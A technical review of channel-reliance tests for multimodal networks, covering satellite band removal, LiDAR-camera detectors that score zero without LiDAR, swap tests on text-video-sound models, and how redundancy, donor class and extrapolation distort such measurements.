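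The designs differ mainly in how they combine the bands. SatMAE processes groups of similar bands separately, then averages their features. DOFA and Flex mix all bands before the main part of the network. DOFA uses each band's wavelength to help mix them, while Flex learns its mixing rules entirely from data. The table shows how many points the score falls when two shortwave-infrared bands are removed. These bands have longer wavelengths than near-infrared and respond to moisture.

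| Dataset | Task | SatMAE | DOFA | Flex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet, land cover | classification | 0.4 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Brick kilns | classification | −0.1 | −0.1 | 3.8 |
| EuroSAT, land cover | classification | 0.8 | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Cashew plantations | segmentation | 2.8 | 1.9 | 14.2 |
| South African crops | segmentation | 1.1 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

The falls tend to be larger for segmentation, but this may not reflect a difference between tasks. Both segmentation datasets are about crops, where moisture helps distinguish one kind of plant from another, and none of the classification datasets is. Dias and colleagues attribute the pattern to this difference in content. The cashew scores are also unstable. Flex's score without the two bands has a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the test set has only 50 images.

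The network's design mattered in both tasks. Flex lost more than SatMAE and DOFA on all five datasets. To check that the loss was not simply due to having fewer bands, Dias and colleagues removed two bands at the edge of the visible range instead. Flex's score then fell by only 1.5 points on cashew plantations and 1.1 on South African crops.

Some scores rose when bands were removed. For example, SatMAE identified brick kilns with 93.9% accuracy from ten bands and 95.7% from four. Dias and colleagues suggest that averaging over fewer groups of bands dilutes the useful features less.

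Neither study isolates NIR. The smallest set of bands in the main experiments of Dias and colleagues still includes both RGB and NIR, and Simumba and colleagues removed everything except RGB at once. Their results also can't go on the same scale as the others, because the studies retrained different amounts of the network:

| Study | What happens to the channel | What is retrained | What the fall measures |
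|---|---|---|---|
| Godfrey and colleagues | swapped or damaged | nothing | reliance of the trained network |
| Liao and colleagues | set to zero | nothing | reliance, plus any harm from the zeros |
| Dias and colleagues | left out | the final part | what frozen features can still support |
| Simumba and colleagues | left out | the whole network | value of the bands to an adapted network |

Freezing can itself change a comparison between networks. Simumba and colleagues found that it reversed the order of more than 20% of model pairs.

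### An experiment that would decide

One could test whether the task affects which channels a network relies on by keeping the images the same and changing only the task. This is possible with the US3D tiles because their pixel labels can also be used to derive labels for whole images. After cutting the tiles into small patches, one could train segmentation networks to label every pixel and classification networks to predict the most common class in each patch.

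Everything else should be the same for both tasks, including the ResNet50 backbone, its starting weights, the scaling of the bands, the optimiser and a cross-entropy loss. The layers that join the channels should also be identical, with the classifier averaging over positions only after those layers. Accuracy can serve as the score for both tasks, measured over pixels for segmentation and over patches for classification. The experiment needs 40 networks, ten for each combination of the two tasks and two fusion designs, but with small patches each would take much less compute to train than the originals.

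For each network, one can subtract the drop in performance when RGB is corrupted from the drop when NIR is corrupted, using both the swap test and corruptions that do not move pixels. These differences can then be used to compare late fusion with early fusion within each task.

If late fusion makes the new classifiers rely more on NIR and the new segmentation networks rely more on RGB, as in the original experiments, the task matters even when the images are the same. If it makes both rely more on RGB, the original contrast probably came from the images, the labels or the training. The ten networks of a single design might also differ in which channel they rely on more. In that case, the original segmentation result could have been due to chance in one training run, and the easiest first step would be to train the two US3D fusion designs a few more times.

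## What does the test show for camera and LiDAR systems and for models of text, images and sound?

Object detectors for driving from 2022 and earlier relied so heavily on LiDAR that they found nothing without it, even when their cameras worked normally. Models that answer questions from text, images and sound depend less on any single input. Wrong text usually lowers their performance most and wrong sound least, but damaged images can lower it as much as damaged text.

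### Detectors without LiDAR

A 3D object detector draws a box around each car, pedestrian or other object it finds around a vehicle, at the object's position in space. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a detector finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) simulated sensor faults in two driving datasets, nuScenes and Waymo, and ran existing detectors on the corrupted data without retraining them. PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion combine LiDAR with cameras, CenterPoint uses only LiDAR, and DETR3D uses only cameras. The table shows their mAP on nuScenes, out of 100.

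| Detector | Intact | No LiDAR points | Each object loses its points with 50% probability | Half of LiDAR frames out of date | Only front camera works | Half of camera frames out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 0 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 31.6 | 42.1 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 0 | 34.0 | 35.2 | 17.5 | 48.3 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0 | 34.6 | 33.4 | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | 56.8 | 0 | 28.4 | 26.1 | – | – |
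| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.9 | – | – | – | 3.3 | 17.3 |

All three fusion detectors scored zero without LiDAR, although their six cameras still worked. The images contained usable information, since DETR3D scored 34.9 from cameras alone. The fusion detectors either had not learned to find objects without LiDAR or had no way to do so.

The design of PointAugmenting and MVX-Net explains why they fail without LiDAR. They project each laser point onto the image and add the image features from that spot to the point. Without points, they have nowhere to attach the image features, so removing LiDAR also makes the camera input unusable. A system with a separate detector for each sensor would avoid this problem if it merged their results only at the end, but it would be harder to train as a whole and have more parts to maintain.

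Partial faults show the same dependence. In one test, each object had a 50% chance of losing all its laser points, while the images stayed intact. If a detector missed every affected object and found the others as usual, its mAP would fall by about half. mAP actually fell by 44% for MVX-Net, 48% for TransFusion and 55% for PointAugmenting, compared with 50% for CenterPoint, which uses no cameras. The three detectors with cameras therefore found few of the objects that were missing from the LiDAR data.

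Narrowing the LiDAR's field of view had a similar effect. TransFusion kept 44% of its mAP when the LiDAR covered half of the surroundings and 30% when it covered a third. CenterPoint kept 41% and 27%. Both detectors found objects mainly in the area the LiDAR covered.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* proposes a useful standard: when one sensor fails, a fused detector should do no worse than a detector built for the remaining sensor alone. All three fused detectors fell short of this standard when LiDAR failed. They scored zero, while DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scored 34.9 points.

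### Detectors with missing or dark camera images

Losing cameras harmed TransFusion far less. With only the front camera working, its mAP fell from 66.9 to 64.4. The drop was small because adding cameras had improved the model only slightly.

Not all fusion detectors can do without their cameras. MVX-Net's mAP fell from 61.0 to 17.5 when only the front camera worked, far below the 56.8 that CenterPoint reached without any cameras. MVX-Net therefore relied heavily on both cameras and LiDAR, and losing either could disable it. The effect also depended on the data, since the same fault on Waymo lowered its score only from 59.7 to 54.3.

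In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested a later detector, BEVFusion, along with TransFusion and AutoAlignV2. They mainly report the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Half of the score is mAP, and the other half measures how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, direction, speed and state of the objects it finds. The table compares one BEVFusion network trained on both sensors with two others, each trained on a single sensor.

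| BEVFusion network | Input at test time | NDS | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on cameras | cameras | 0.4122 | 0.3556 |
| Trained on LiDAR | LiDAR | 0.6927 | 0.6468 |
| Trained on both | both | 0.7138 | 0.6852 |
| Trained on both | LiDAR, with black camera images | 0.6802 | 0.6247 |
| Trained on both | cameras, with LiDAR for only the front quarter of the view | 0.3340 | 0.0789 |

Xie and colleagues kept a quarter of the LiDAR view because every detector's NDS fell to zero without any points. Even so, the fused network's mAP fell by 88%, to less than a quarter of the camera-only network's. Training with LiDAR had left it much worse at using its cameras alone.

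NDS fell by only 53%, which understates the failure. Half of the score measures how accurately a network describes the objects it finds, and the fused network still described the few it found fairly accurately. That half accounts for about 0.29 of the remaining 0.334. mAP is a better measure of whether a vehicle will notice a pedestrian.

Dark camera images lowered the fused network's NDS from 0.7138 to 0.6787, averaged over three levels of darkness. This drop of 0.0351 measures how much the fused network relies on its cameras. The LiDAR-only network scored 0.6928 in the same comparison, so combining LiDAR with dark images was slightly worse than using LiDAR alone. Xie and colleagues describe this as a drop from 0.6928 to 0.6787, but those scores belong to two different networks.

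Completely black images caused almost the same fall, 0.0336. The dark images may therefore have done little harm beyond depriving the network of useful pictures. They were clearly poor inputs, since they reduced the NDS of the camera-only BEVFusion from 0.4121 to 0.1076. For TransFusion, black images lowered the NDS from 0.6887 to 0.6464, while dark ones lowered it only to 0.6663.

All of these fusion detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so the results don't show how detectors from 2025 and 2026 perform when LiDAR fails. Newer detectors could behave quite differently if they were trained with missing sensors or process images through a separate path. The closest recent evidence comes from the segmentation networks of Liao and colleagues, which kept part of their performance without depth, the input they relied on most. But those networks did a different task on simulated scenes.

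### Replacing text, video or sound

The same question applies to models that take text, video and sound, and here the swap test can cover every combination of inputs. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) wrote questions about 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog or someone playing the guitar. Each question comes with a video, a sound recording and a written description of the same object or event. The model has to recognise it and recall a fact about it, such as the number of strings on a guitar.

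The researchers then replaced the inputs with material about something else, testing all eight combinations, from no inputs replaced to all three. They did this for 255 questions, once with real recordings and once with generated ones, for a total of 4,080 items. For each item, the model chooses between the correct answer, three answers that would be correct for other objects or events, and an option to abstain.

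This design is meant to separate a model's reliance on an input from the amount of information in that input. People given any one input alone recognised its subject 93% to 95% of the time. So if a model does much worse after losing one input than another, unequal information is a less likely reason than it would be for ordinary videos.

The ten models included Gemini 2.0, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which received a written description of the sound instead of the sound. The other seven were open models. The table shows average accuracy with generated recordings when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

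| Replaced inputs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Sound | 89.3% |
| Video | 83.9% |
| Text | 70.5% |
| Video and sound | 79.6% |
| Text and sound | 68.7% |
| Text and video | 36.4% |
| All three | 52.6% (almost always by abstaining) |

Replacing the text lowered accuracy the most in all ten models, by an average of 19.5 points. Replacing the video lowered it by 6.1 points, and replacing the sound by less than one. Text therefore mattered more than the other channels, much as the question mattered more than the image in earlier tests of visual question answering. But the models still answered 70.5% of the questions correctly with the wrong text, so they did not depend on text the way the detectors depended on LiDAR.

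The answer options probably made the models look more resistant to corruption than they were. When two of the three inputs are wrong, all three usually show different things, yet human annotators judged that abstaining was right for at most 4% of these items, probably because the options rarely included an answer that fitted the replacement material. A model could then find the intact input by checking which of the three matched an option.

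A test without answer options supports this. Two versions of Qwen3-Omni answered about 66% of the questions correctly with all inputs intact, but only 3% to 9% with two inputs replaced. Their accuracy was lowest, between 0.8% and 4.3%, when the text was the only correct input. A model that simply followed the text would have answered these questions correctly, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that text dominates. Replacing only the text still lowered accuracy by about 20 points more than replacing only another input. Text clearly matters in both formats, but the models do not always follow it when the other inputs contradict it.

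Al Nazi and colleagues also use Shapley values to divide the credit for accuracy among the inputs. Sound gets a negative value in seven of the ten models, and they conclude that it is actively harmful in most of them. The scoring could produce this result even if sound did no harm. Abstaining almost always counts as correct when all three inputs are wrong, but usually counts as an error when only the sound is right. A model that ignores sound and abstains whenever the inputs conflict would therefore lose accuracy when the sound changed from wrong to right.

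The results for individual models fit this explanation. Gemini 2.0 abstained most often when all inputs were replaced, and it has the most negative value for sound. Its accuracy was 81.8% when all inputs were replaced and 10.2% when only the sound was correct. The three models with positive values for sound abstained least often when all inputs were replaced.

The written descriptions are short narratives, and Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that these may give a model more information than the recordings do, which could partly explain the large effect of text. People recognised the three inputs about equally well, but they may not have been equally easy for a model.

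### Damaging an input without removing it

Replacing an input creates an outright contradiction. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested milder faults that leave every input present and readable. They used 14 kinds of damage, including deleting or shuffling words, adding noise to the images, and muting parts of the sound. Each kind had four strengths, labelled 10, 30, 50 and 70. They tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, on 273 multiple-choice questions from three existing collections.

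Accuracy on the intact questions ranged from 64.2% to 84.2%. The table shows the average fall in accuracy across the 14 models for the five most harmful kinds of damage at strength 70.

| Damage | Average fall in points |
|---|---|
| Noise in the images | 11.4 |
| Deleted words | 11.3 |
| Shuffled words | 11.2 |
| Muted sound | 7.5 |
| Removed stretches of sound | 7.2 |

By this measure, no single input dominates. The worst damage to images reduced accuracy as much as the worst damage to text, and sound mattered more than in the replacement test. Kang and colleagues found that in all 14 models, accuracy fell fastest as text damage increased. But their average for images covers seven kinds of damage, and some, such as low resolution, barely affected the models. With a different selection of image damage, accuracy might not have fallen fastest for text.

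It is also unclear what the text corruption affected. Kang and colleagues write that the question and answer options stay fixed, but their illustration lists them as the text input. If the question was corrupted, part of the drop in performance came from the model lacking a clear question to answer, so the drop would be weaker evidence that the model relies on text for information about the scene.

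Some of the damage also made the questions harder for people. For five test conditions, Kang and colleagues kept only the items that people could still answer and compared the models' losses with people's. The models lost more than people did in every condition, by 5.5 points with damaged sound and by 8.8 to 10.9 points in the text, image and combined conditions.

Four of the models also received questions with all three inputs damaged at once. The next table shows the average drop in accuracy when damage to one input increased and damage to the other two stayed the same. The damage setting rose from 30 to 70 for text and images, and from 30 to 50 for sound.

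| Model | More deleted words | More image noise | More muted sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 3.3 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.6 | 0.8 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 0.1 | 3.4 | −1.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.2 | −2.9 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that image damage accounts for most of the combined loss in all four models, while text and sound contribute little. These averages, calculated from their published accuracies, support this conclusion for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and mostly for MiniCPM-o 4.5. In the two Gemini models, text damage lowered accuracy at least as much as image damage. The test had only 273 questions, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

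Accuracy rose in all four models when more of the sound was muted, probably because the items that remained at the stronger setting were easier. People had checked the damaged recordings and discarded those they could no longer understand. Across all image and sound damage, they kept 95.6% of the randomly damaged versions at strength 10 and 63.9% at strength 70. The measured falls in accuracy at high strengths are therefore probably underestimates, especially for muted sound.

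*Modality Fault Lines* reports, as one of its main claims, that when the images were very noisy, all 14 models did worse with a few words missing than with many. A possible explanation is that a model relies on text that still looks mostly intact, and relies more on the other inputs once the text is obviously broken. Kang and colleagues caution that their test can't identify the cause. The pattern reversed when the sound was damaged too, with heavier text damage doing more harm in all eight comparisons, two for each of the four models. The effect may therefore depend on which questions remained after the checks, or on having intact sound to use instead.

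The four models scored at least 63% even with all three inputs damaged, compared with at least 73% on intact questions. These faults did far less harm than removing LiDAR, which made the detectors fail completely. This is partly because the damage left much of each input usable, whereas the LiDAR test removed all the LiDAR data.

### Dominant channels and attacks

A dominant channel is a single point of failure. If a detector finds nothing without LiDAR, a fault or attack that disables the LiDAR disables the whole detector, and adding cameras does not help. A designer who only counted sensors would wrongly conclude that the system had a backup.

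A model may remain confident even when corrupted inputs make it less accurate. When Al Nazi and colleagues replaced two of the three inputs, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, but the average probability it gave its chosen answer only fell from 99.7% to 98.5%. A system that passed questions to a person only when the model's confidence was low would rarely have done so.

An attacker who fully controls a channel could cause at least the fall in performance measured by the test, because they could also blank the input or replace it at random. They could do more harm by searching for the most harmful input, as Yang and colleagues did, so a small fall in the swap test doesn't show that a channel is safe.

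Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, measured the effect of attacking only the camera input or only the LiDAR input. They built four versions of one detector, which draws boxes on the front camera's image instead of locating objects in 3D space. On unaltered Waymo data, the early-fusion version had a mAP of 0.361, the late-fusion version 0.350, the camera-only version 0.322 and the LiDAR-only version 0.238.

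When one sensor was attacked, the fusion networks usually did better than the network that had only that sensor. The intact sensor evidently provided some protection, so fusion does not have to create a single point of failure. Early fusion did much better than late fusion in one of the four main attack settings and about as well in the other three.

However, doing better than a network whose only input is under attack is a weak standard. By the 2022 benchmark's standard, a fused network under a LiDAR attack should do at least as well as a network that uses only the intact camera. If it does worse, adding LiDAR has made the system easier to defeat.

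Wang and colleagues also attacked AVOD, an existing fusion detector of a different design. Both of its channels were very vulnerable, LiDAR more so than the camera. This is consistent with AVOD relying mainly on LiDAR, like the later 3D detectors, but the experiment doesn't establish how much AVOD relied on either channel because it compared attacks, not ordinary sensor loss. Changes to a photograph and changes to laser measurements also have no common scale, so one attack may have been stronger than the other.

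AVOD was much more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks than the other fusion networks, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because it represents LiDAR data differently. If they are right, two networks could rely equally on LiDAR but differ in how easily an attacker can exploit that reliance.

Protecting only the more vulnerable channel can create a new weakness, because fusion networks trained on examples with attacks on one sensor often became weaker against attacks on the other. Training with attacks on both sensors worked better, but the improvement was small and did not occur in every setting.

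One could test directly whether reliance predicts vulnerability by running the swap test on each channel of a range of fusion detectors, then attacking each channel of the same detectors separately. The attack limits would be chosen to do equal harm to single-sensor networks. If the channel with the larger swap score were usually easier to attack, developers could use the swap test to decide which sensor to protect first.

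## Why can a small drop hide real use of a channel?

A channel can contribute to every answer a network gives and still score zero in the swap test, because other channels carry the same information. Suppose a network has three channels, and each one always equals the correct answer, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network adds the three numbers and outputs the sign of the total, so it takes a majority vote.

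| Channels swapped | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 100% |
| Two, from different donors | 75% |
| Two, from the same donor | 50% |
| All three, from different donors | 50% |

A single swapped channel is wrong half the time, but the other two always outvote it. Testing the channels one at a time would therefore suggest that the network relies on none of them, even though they are its only input. Two channels swapped in from different donors are both wrong a quarter of the time. Two from the same donor always agree, so they are both wrong half the time, and accuracy is no better than with all three swapped.

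Adding more voting channels hides more of the network's use of each one. With five voters, it takes three swaps to cause any errors, and three swaps from different donors lower accuracy only to 87.5%. In the artificial data of Gat and colleagues, by contrast, the answer depended on a product, and swapping either channel removed the whole gain. In the three-voter case, Shapley values would give each voter equal credit.

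### Many weightings fit the same clean data

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, analyse redundancy in a linear model with two sources. The correct answer is

y = β₁·z₁ + β₂·z₂ + β₃·z₃

Only source 1 carries z₁ (colour from a camera, for example), only source 2 carries z₂ (such as depth from LiDAR), and both carry z₃ (such as whether there is an object at all). A model that receives both sources gets two copies of z₃ and can give them separate weights, g₁ and g₂:

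f = β₁·z₁ + g₁·z₃ + β₂·z₂ + g₂·z₃

This model makes no errors on clean data as long as g₁ + g₂ = β₃. Clean data therefore determine the sum of the two weights but not how the model divides it between the sources.

The division matters once one source becomes noisy. Add independent noise, with mean zero and variance σ², to every number from source 1. The correct terms cancel, which leaves an error of β₁·ε₁ + g₁·ε₃, where ε₁ and ε₃ are the noise in z₁ and in source 1's copy of z₃. Because the noise terms are uncorrelated, the average squared errors are

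source 1 noisy: σ²(‖β₁‖² + ‖g₁‖²)

source 2 noisy: σ²(‖β₂‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The table works this out for β₁ = 1, β₂ = 2, β₃ = 4 and σ² = 1.

| g₁ | g₂ | Error on clean data | Error with source 1 noisy | Error with source 2 noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 2.375 | 1.625 | 0 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 4 |

Swapping a source has the same effect as noise here, and if the three signals are independent and each has a variance of 1, it produces exactly twice the errors in the table. The first and last models are equally accurate on clean data, but a swap test would show that one relies mainly on source 2 and the other mainly on source 1.

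Sharing a signal also makes each source look less important than its weight suggests. If k sources carry z₃ and divide its weight equally, each has a weight of β₃/k, and losing one source's copy causes only 1/k² of the squared error that would come from losing a single source with the full weight. With two sources, each loss causes a quarter of that error, so the two errors add up to only half of it.

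Kim and Ghosh look for the weights that make the larger of the two errors as small as possible. Usually these are the weights that make the errors equal, as in the third row:

g₁ = ½ × (1 + (‖β₂‖² − ‖β₁‖²) / ‖β₃‖²) × β₃

The paper's main text omits the final β₃, but the proof includes it. If ‖β₂‖² is larger than ‖β₁‖² + ‖β₃‖², it is best to take the shared signal entirely from source 1, because the weights that equalize the two errors would make both larger. Training with noise in all sources at once, which is more common, leads to an equal split instead. In the example's second row, which uses this split, the larger error is 8 instead of 6.64.

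### A detector trained for single-sensor noise

In a deep network, nobody knows in advance which weights handle the shared information, so Kim and Ghosh pursue the same goal through training. Their method alternates between clean and noisy steps. In each noisy step, it makes one copy of the training examples for each source, adds noise to only that source, and updates the network on the copy with the largest loss. A faster version adds noise to each source in turn, without checking which one gives the largest loss.

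They tested this on AVOD, the camera and LiDAR detector that Wang and colleagues later attacked, using the cars in the KITTI driving dataset. The noise was strong, with a standard deviation of 191 for camera pixels on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows the average precision (out of 100) for 3D boxes around cars that KITTI rates as easy, from a version of AVOD that averages the camera and LiDAR features. The third column is the published worst score plus the published gap between the two sources.

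| Training | Clean | Less harmful source noisy | More harmful source noisy | Both noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 76.4 | 74.1 | 47.4 | 28.1 |
| Noise in both sources at once | 76.0 | 76.0 | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| Noise in the worst single source | 76.3 | 75.4 | 71.7 | 69.3 |
| Noise in each source in turn | 77.5 | 77.2 | 71.7 | 71.6 |

The first row is a real case of hidden use. Noise in the source where it does less harm lowers the score by only 2.3 points when the other source is clean, but by 19.3 points when the other source is noisy too. Testing one source at a time would have suggested that the detector hardly needs this source. The published scores do not identify which sensor it is.

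Training on the worst single source raised the lowest score from 47.4 to 71.7 and narrowed the gap between the sources from 26.7 to 3.7 points. In the linear model, lowering sensitivity to one source raises sensitivity to the other, but in AVOD the fall for the less harmful source also shrank, from 2.3 to 0.9 points. The detector still scored 69.3 with both sources noisy. It had probably learned to extract useful features from noisy inputs as well as to balance the sources. A small fall under a type of noise used in training is therefore poor evidence that a network makes little use of a channel.

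Another version of the detector is closer to the majority vote. Kim and Ghosh froze the layers that extract features from each source and retrained only the later layers, adding noise to one source at a time. This detector scored 75.8 on clean data. Noise in a single source lowered the score by at most 5.7 points, to 70.1, while noise in both lowered it by 22.5 points, to 53.3.

The remedy of training on the worst single source lowered the clean score for moderately difficult cars from 72.7 to 67.1. The results also seem to come from one trained detector per method, since the five repetitions changed only the noise.

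### The range of reliance among equally good models

The way AVOD combined its sources also made a large difference. Three versions trained on clean data were tested on easy cars, both with clean inputs and with noise in the source where it did more harm. With noise, the score fell from 76.4 to 47.4 for the version that averaged the features and from 77.8 to 62.0 for the one that mixed them with learned weights. The version that stacked the features had the highest clean score and the largest drop, from 78.4 to 31.2.

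Fisher and colleagues propose measuring this variation directly. They choose a reference model and a tolerance ε, and collect every model of a given kind whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference model. They call this a Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. The lowest and highest model reliance in the set form a range, which they call model class reliance:

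[ min MR(f), max MR(f) ], over all models f with E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(reference)] + ε

If the upper end of the range is low, no good model relies much on the channel, and one can leave it out with little loss of performance. If the lower end is high, every good model relies on it heavily. A wide range means that models can fit the data well while differing greatly in how much they rely on the channel, so one can infer little about one model from the result for another.

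The linear example shows where the two ends of the range come from. If g₁ can be anything from 0 to 4, the error from noise in source 1 ranges from 1 to 17. Every model that fits the clean data perfectly has an error of at least 1 under this noise, because only source 1 carries z₁. Any error above 1 depends on how the model splits the shared signal between the sources. Without a limit on the weights, the error can be arbitrarily large, since g₁ = 100 and g₂ = −96 also fit the clean data perfectly.

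Fisher and colleagues used such a range to study COMPAS, a proprietary score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the model, so they calculated the range for models that predicted its scores nearly as well as their reference model did. They concluded that race and sex were probably not the dominant factors, assuming that at least one of their models relied on those variables as much as COMPAS did.

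They describe the exact calculation for neural networks as an open problem. But every good network gives one point in the range, so training a few gives a lower bound on its width.

The aircraft classifiers of Godfrey and colleagues show how much reliance on a channel can vary among networks with similar accuracy. A network trained on RGB or NIR alone is in effect a fused network that ignores the other channel. All the classifiers scored between 91.8% and 92.5%, so both single-channel networks count as good models under a tolerance of 0.7 points. Swapping NIR would not affect the RGB-only network, but would lower the NIR-only network's accuracy by about 50 points. Across good models, the drop for NIR therefore ranges from zero to at least 50 points, as does the drop for RGB. So a small drop for NIR in one fused network doesn't show that another network trained on the same images would also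 rely little on NIR.

The two channels are also largely redundant. If each single-channel network is right on at least 91.8% of the test images, both are right on at least 83.6% of them, and either channel is enough for those images. A fused network could use both channels and still give the right answer on those images when one channel fails, as the majority vote does.

### Damage that spares the useful features

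A drop can also be small because the damage leaves intact the features that the network uses, as when blur removes the texture of a lawn but not its brightness. Two tests by Kim and Ghosh may show this effect. Both used the version of the AVOD detector with learned mixing weights, trained on clean data. One test added noise, and the other kept only 16 of the 64 LiDAR lasers or deleted three of every four rows of the camera image.

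The detector scored 77.8 on easy cars, and noise in either source lowered that score by at least 12 points. Removing lasers or rows lowered it by 16 points for one source but only 4.4 for the other. Someone who ran only the removal test would have greatly underestimated how much the detector relied on the source with the 4.4-point drop.

The evidence is limited because noise may have been the stronger form of damage. The pattern also depends on the difficulty of the cars. For moderately difficult cars, the smaller of the two falls was 12.8 points under noise and 10.2 with lasers or rows removed. For hard cars the order reversed, with 13.1 points under noise and 16.6 with lasers or rows removed.

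### Donors from the same class

In a swap test, some donors have the same correct answer as the example that receives their data. If the network uses the channel only to identify the class, these swaps don't hurt performance, so they make the average drop smaller.

Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, therefore split the perceptual score in two. One score uses only donors from the same class, and the other uses only donors from other classes:

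P(same) = [Acc(intact) − Acc(swapped within the class)] / Z

P(other) = [Acc(intact) − Acc(swapped with another class)] / Z

Here Z is the network's accuracy on intact data. They argue that the two kinds of swap pull in opposite directions and cancel in the ordinary score. Their argument starts by writing the ordinary score as a sum over all pairs of inputs x₁ and x₂, where x₂ comes from the swapped channel:

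P = (1/Z) × Σ P(x₂) × [P(y\*, x₁ | x₂) − P(y\*, x₁)]

where y\* is the network's answer for the pair. The bracket compares how often x₁ occurs with that answer when x₂ is its real partner and when the partner is random. Hu and colleagues expect it to be positive for two inputs from the same class and negative for inputs from different classes.

For the effects of different swaps to cancel out, same-class swaps would have to raise accuracy. This could happen if an example's own NIR image is unclear and the donor's shows the same type of aircraft more clearly. Suppose 90% of swaps are same-class and raise accuracy by 2 points, while the other 10% lower it by 18 points. The average change is then zero, even though the network uses the channel.

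The published results show dilution instead, and the table gives three of them. The tweets have text and an image, and the network predicts whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. For the sentence pairs, the network predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Data and network | Channel swapped | Ordinary score | Same class | Other class |
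|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, early fusion | text | 65.0 | 0.0 | 97.3 |
| Sentence pairs, early fusion | second sentence | 59.8 | 42.4 | 68.5 |
| Sentence pairs, late fusion | second sentence | 52.3 | 7.1 | 60.7 |

Swapping in text from a tweet with a different sentiment removes nearly all the correct answers, while swapping in text from a tweet with the same sentiment changes nothing. The three classes are equally common, so a third of random donors come from the same class. The ordinary score should then be one third of the same-class score plus two thirds of the other-class score. That gives 64.9, and the published score is 65.0. The lowest of the 24 same-class scores that Hu and colleagues report is −0.6, with an uncertainty of 1.5, so no same-class swap clearly helped.

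Dilution is much stronger when one class is common. If there are two classes and one contains 95% of the images, an ordinary swap lowers the accuracy of a perfect network that depends entirely on the swapped channel by only 9.5 points. This is because 90.5% of donors have the same class as the image they are swapped into, compared with 42.5% in the aircraft images.

The split can also show what kind of information a network uses from a channel. For the sentence pairs, the correct answer depends on how the two sentences relate, so replacing the second sentence with one from another pair should hurt performance even if both pairs have the same label. It does in the early-fusion network, where the same-class score is 42.4. In the late-fusion network the score is only 7.1, which suggests that the network mostly predicts the label from the second sentence alone. The same weighted average gives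 59.8 for early fusion, which matches the published figure, but 42.8 for late fusion, so the published 52.3 may be a misprint.

### Scores that ignore confidence

Accuracy measures only whether the network's top answer is right. In the majority vote, a swapped channel that is wrong reduces the total in favour of the correct answer from 3 to 1, so the network is less confident but gives the same answer. IoU has the same limitation because it uses only the top label for each pixel. The swap and corruption tests of Godfrey and colleagues therefore can't detect a channel that affects only the network's confidence.

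A loss that depends on confidence can detect the change even though accuracy stays the same. Suppose the voting network turns a total of t in favour of the correct answer into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), so a total of 3 gives 95% and a total of 1 gives 73%. The negative logarithm of this probability, a common loss, is 0.049 for intact inputs and averages 0.181 when one channel is swapped. The ratio of Fisher and colleagues, which works with any loss, is then 0.181 / 0.049, or about 3.7, for each channel.

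The rise in loss and the ratio of the loss after a swap to the loss before it both depend on how the network scales its confidence. If the network multiplied every total by ten, its answers and the role of each channel would stay the same, but swapping one channel would raise the loss by only 0.00002, while the ratio would be about 240 million. The relative change in the total is the same at either scale. Swapping one channel lowers the total by a third on average, from 3 to 2 on the original scale and from 30 to 20 on the larger one.

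## Why can a large drop overstate use of a channel?

A swap test pairs the RGB image of one scene with the NIR image of another, such as a wheat field in RGB with a harbour in NIR. No satellite would record such a pair, so the test requires extrapolation, which means applying the network to inputs unlike its training data. Training did not determine how the network should respond to these inputs, and its accuracy may collapse for reasons that have little to do with how it handles real images.

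A small case shows how large the effect can be. Let x₁ and x₂ be numbers from two channels. In all the training data, both equal the correct answer y, which has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. A network computes

f = x₁ + 3(x₁ − x₂)

On real data the bracket is zero, so the network outputs x₁ and makes no errors. Replacing x₂ with the value from an unrelated example makes the output wrong by three times the difference between two independent values. That difference has a variance of 2, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 9 × 2 = 18.

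The table compares this network with three others.

| Network computes | Error on real data | Error with x₂ swapped | Error with x₂ stuck at its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x₁ + 3(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 18 | 9 |

All four networks give the same answers on every real input, yet the last one scores nine times as high on the swap test as the network that uses only x₂. A network that ignored both channels and always output zero would have an error of only 1, so lost information can't account for an error of 18.

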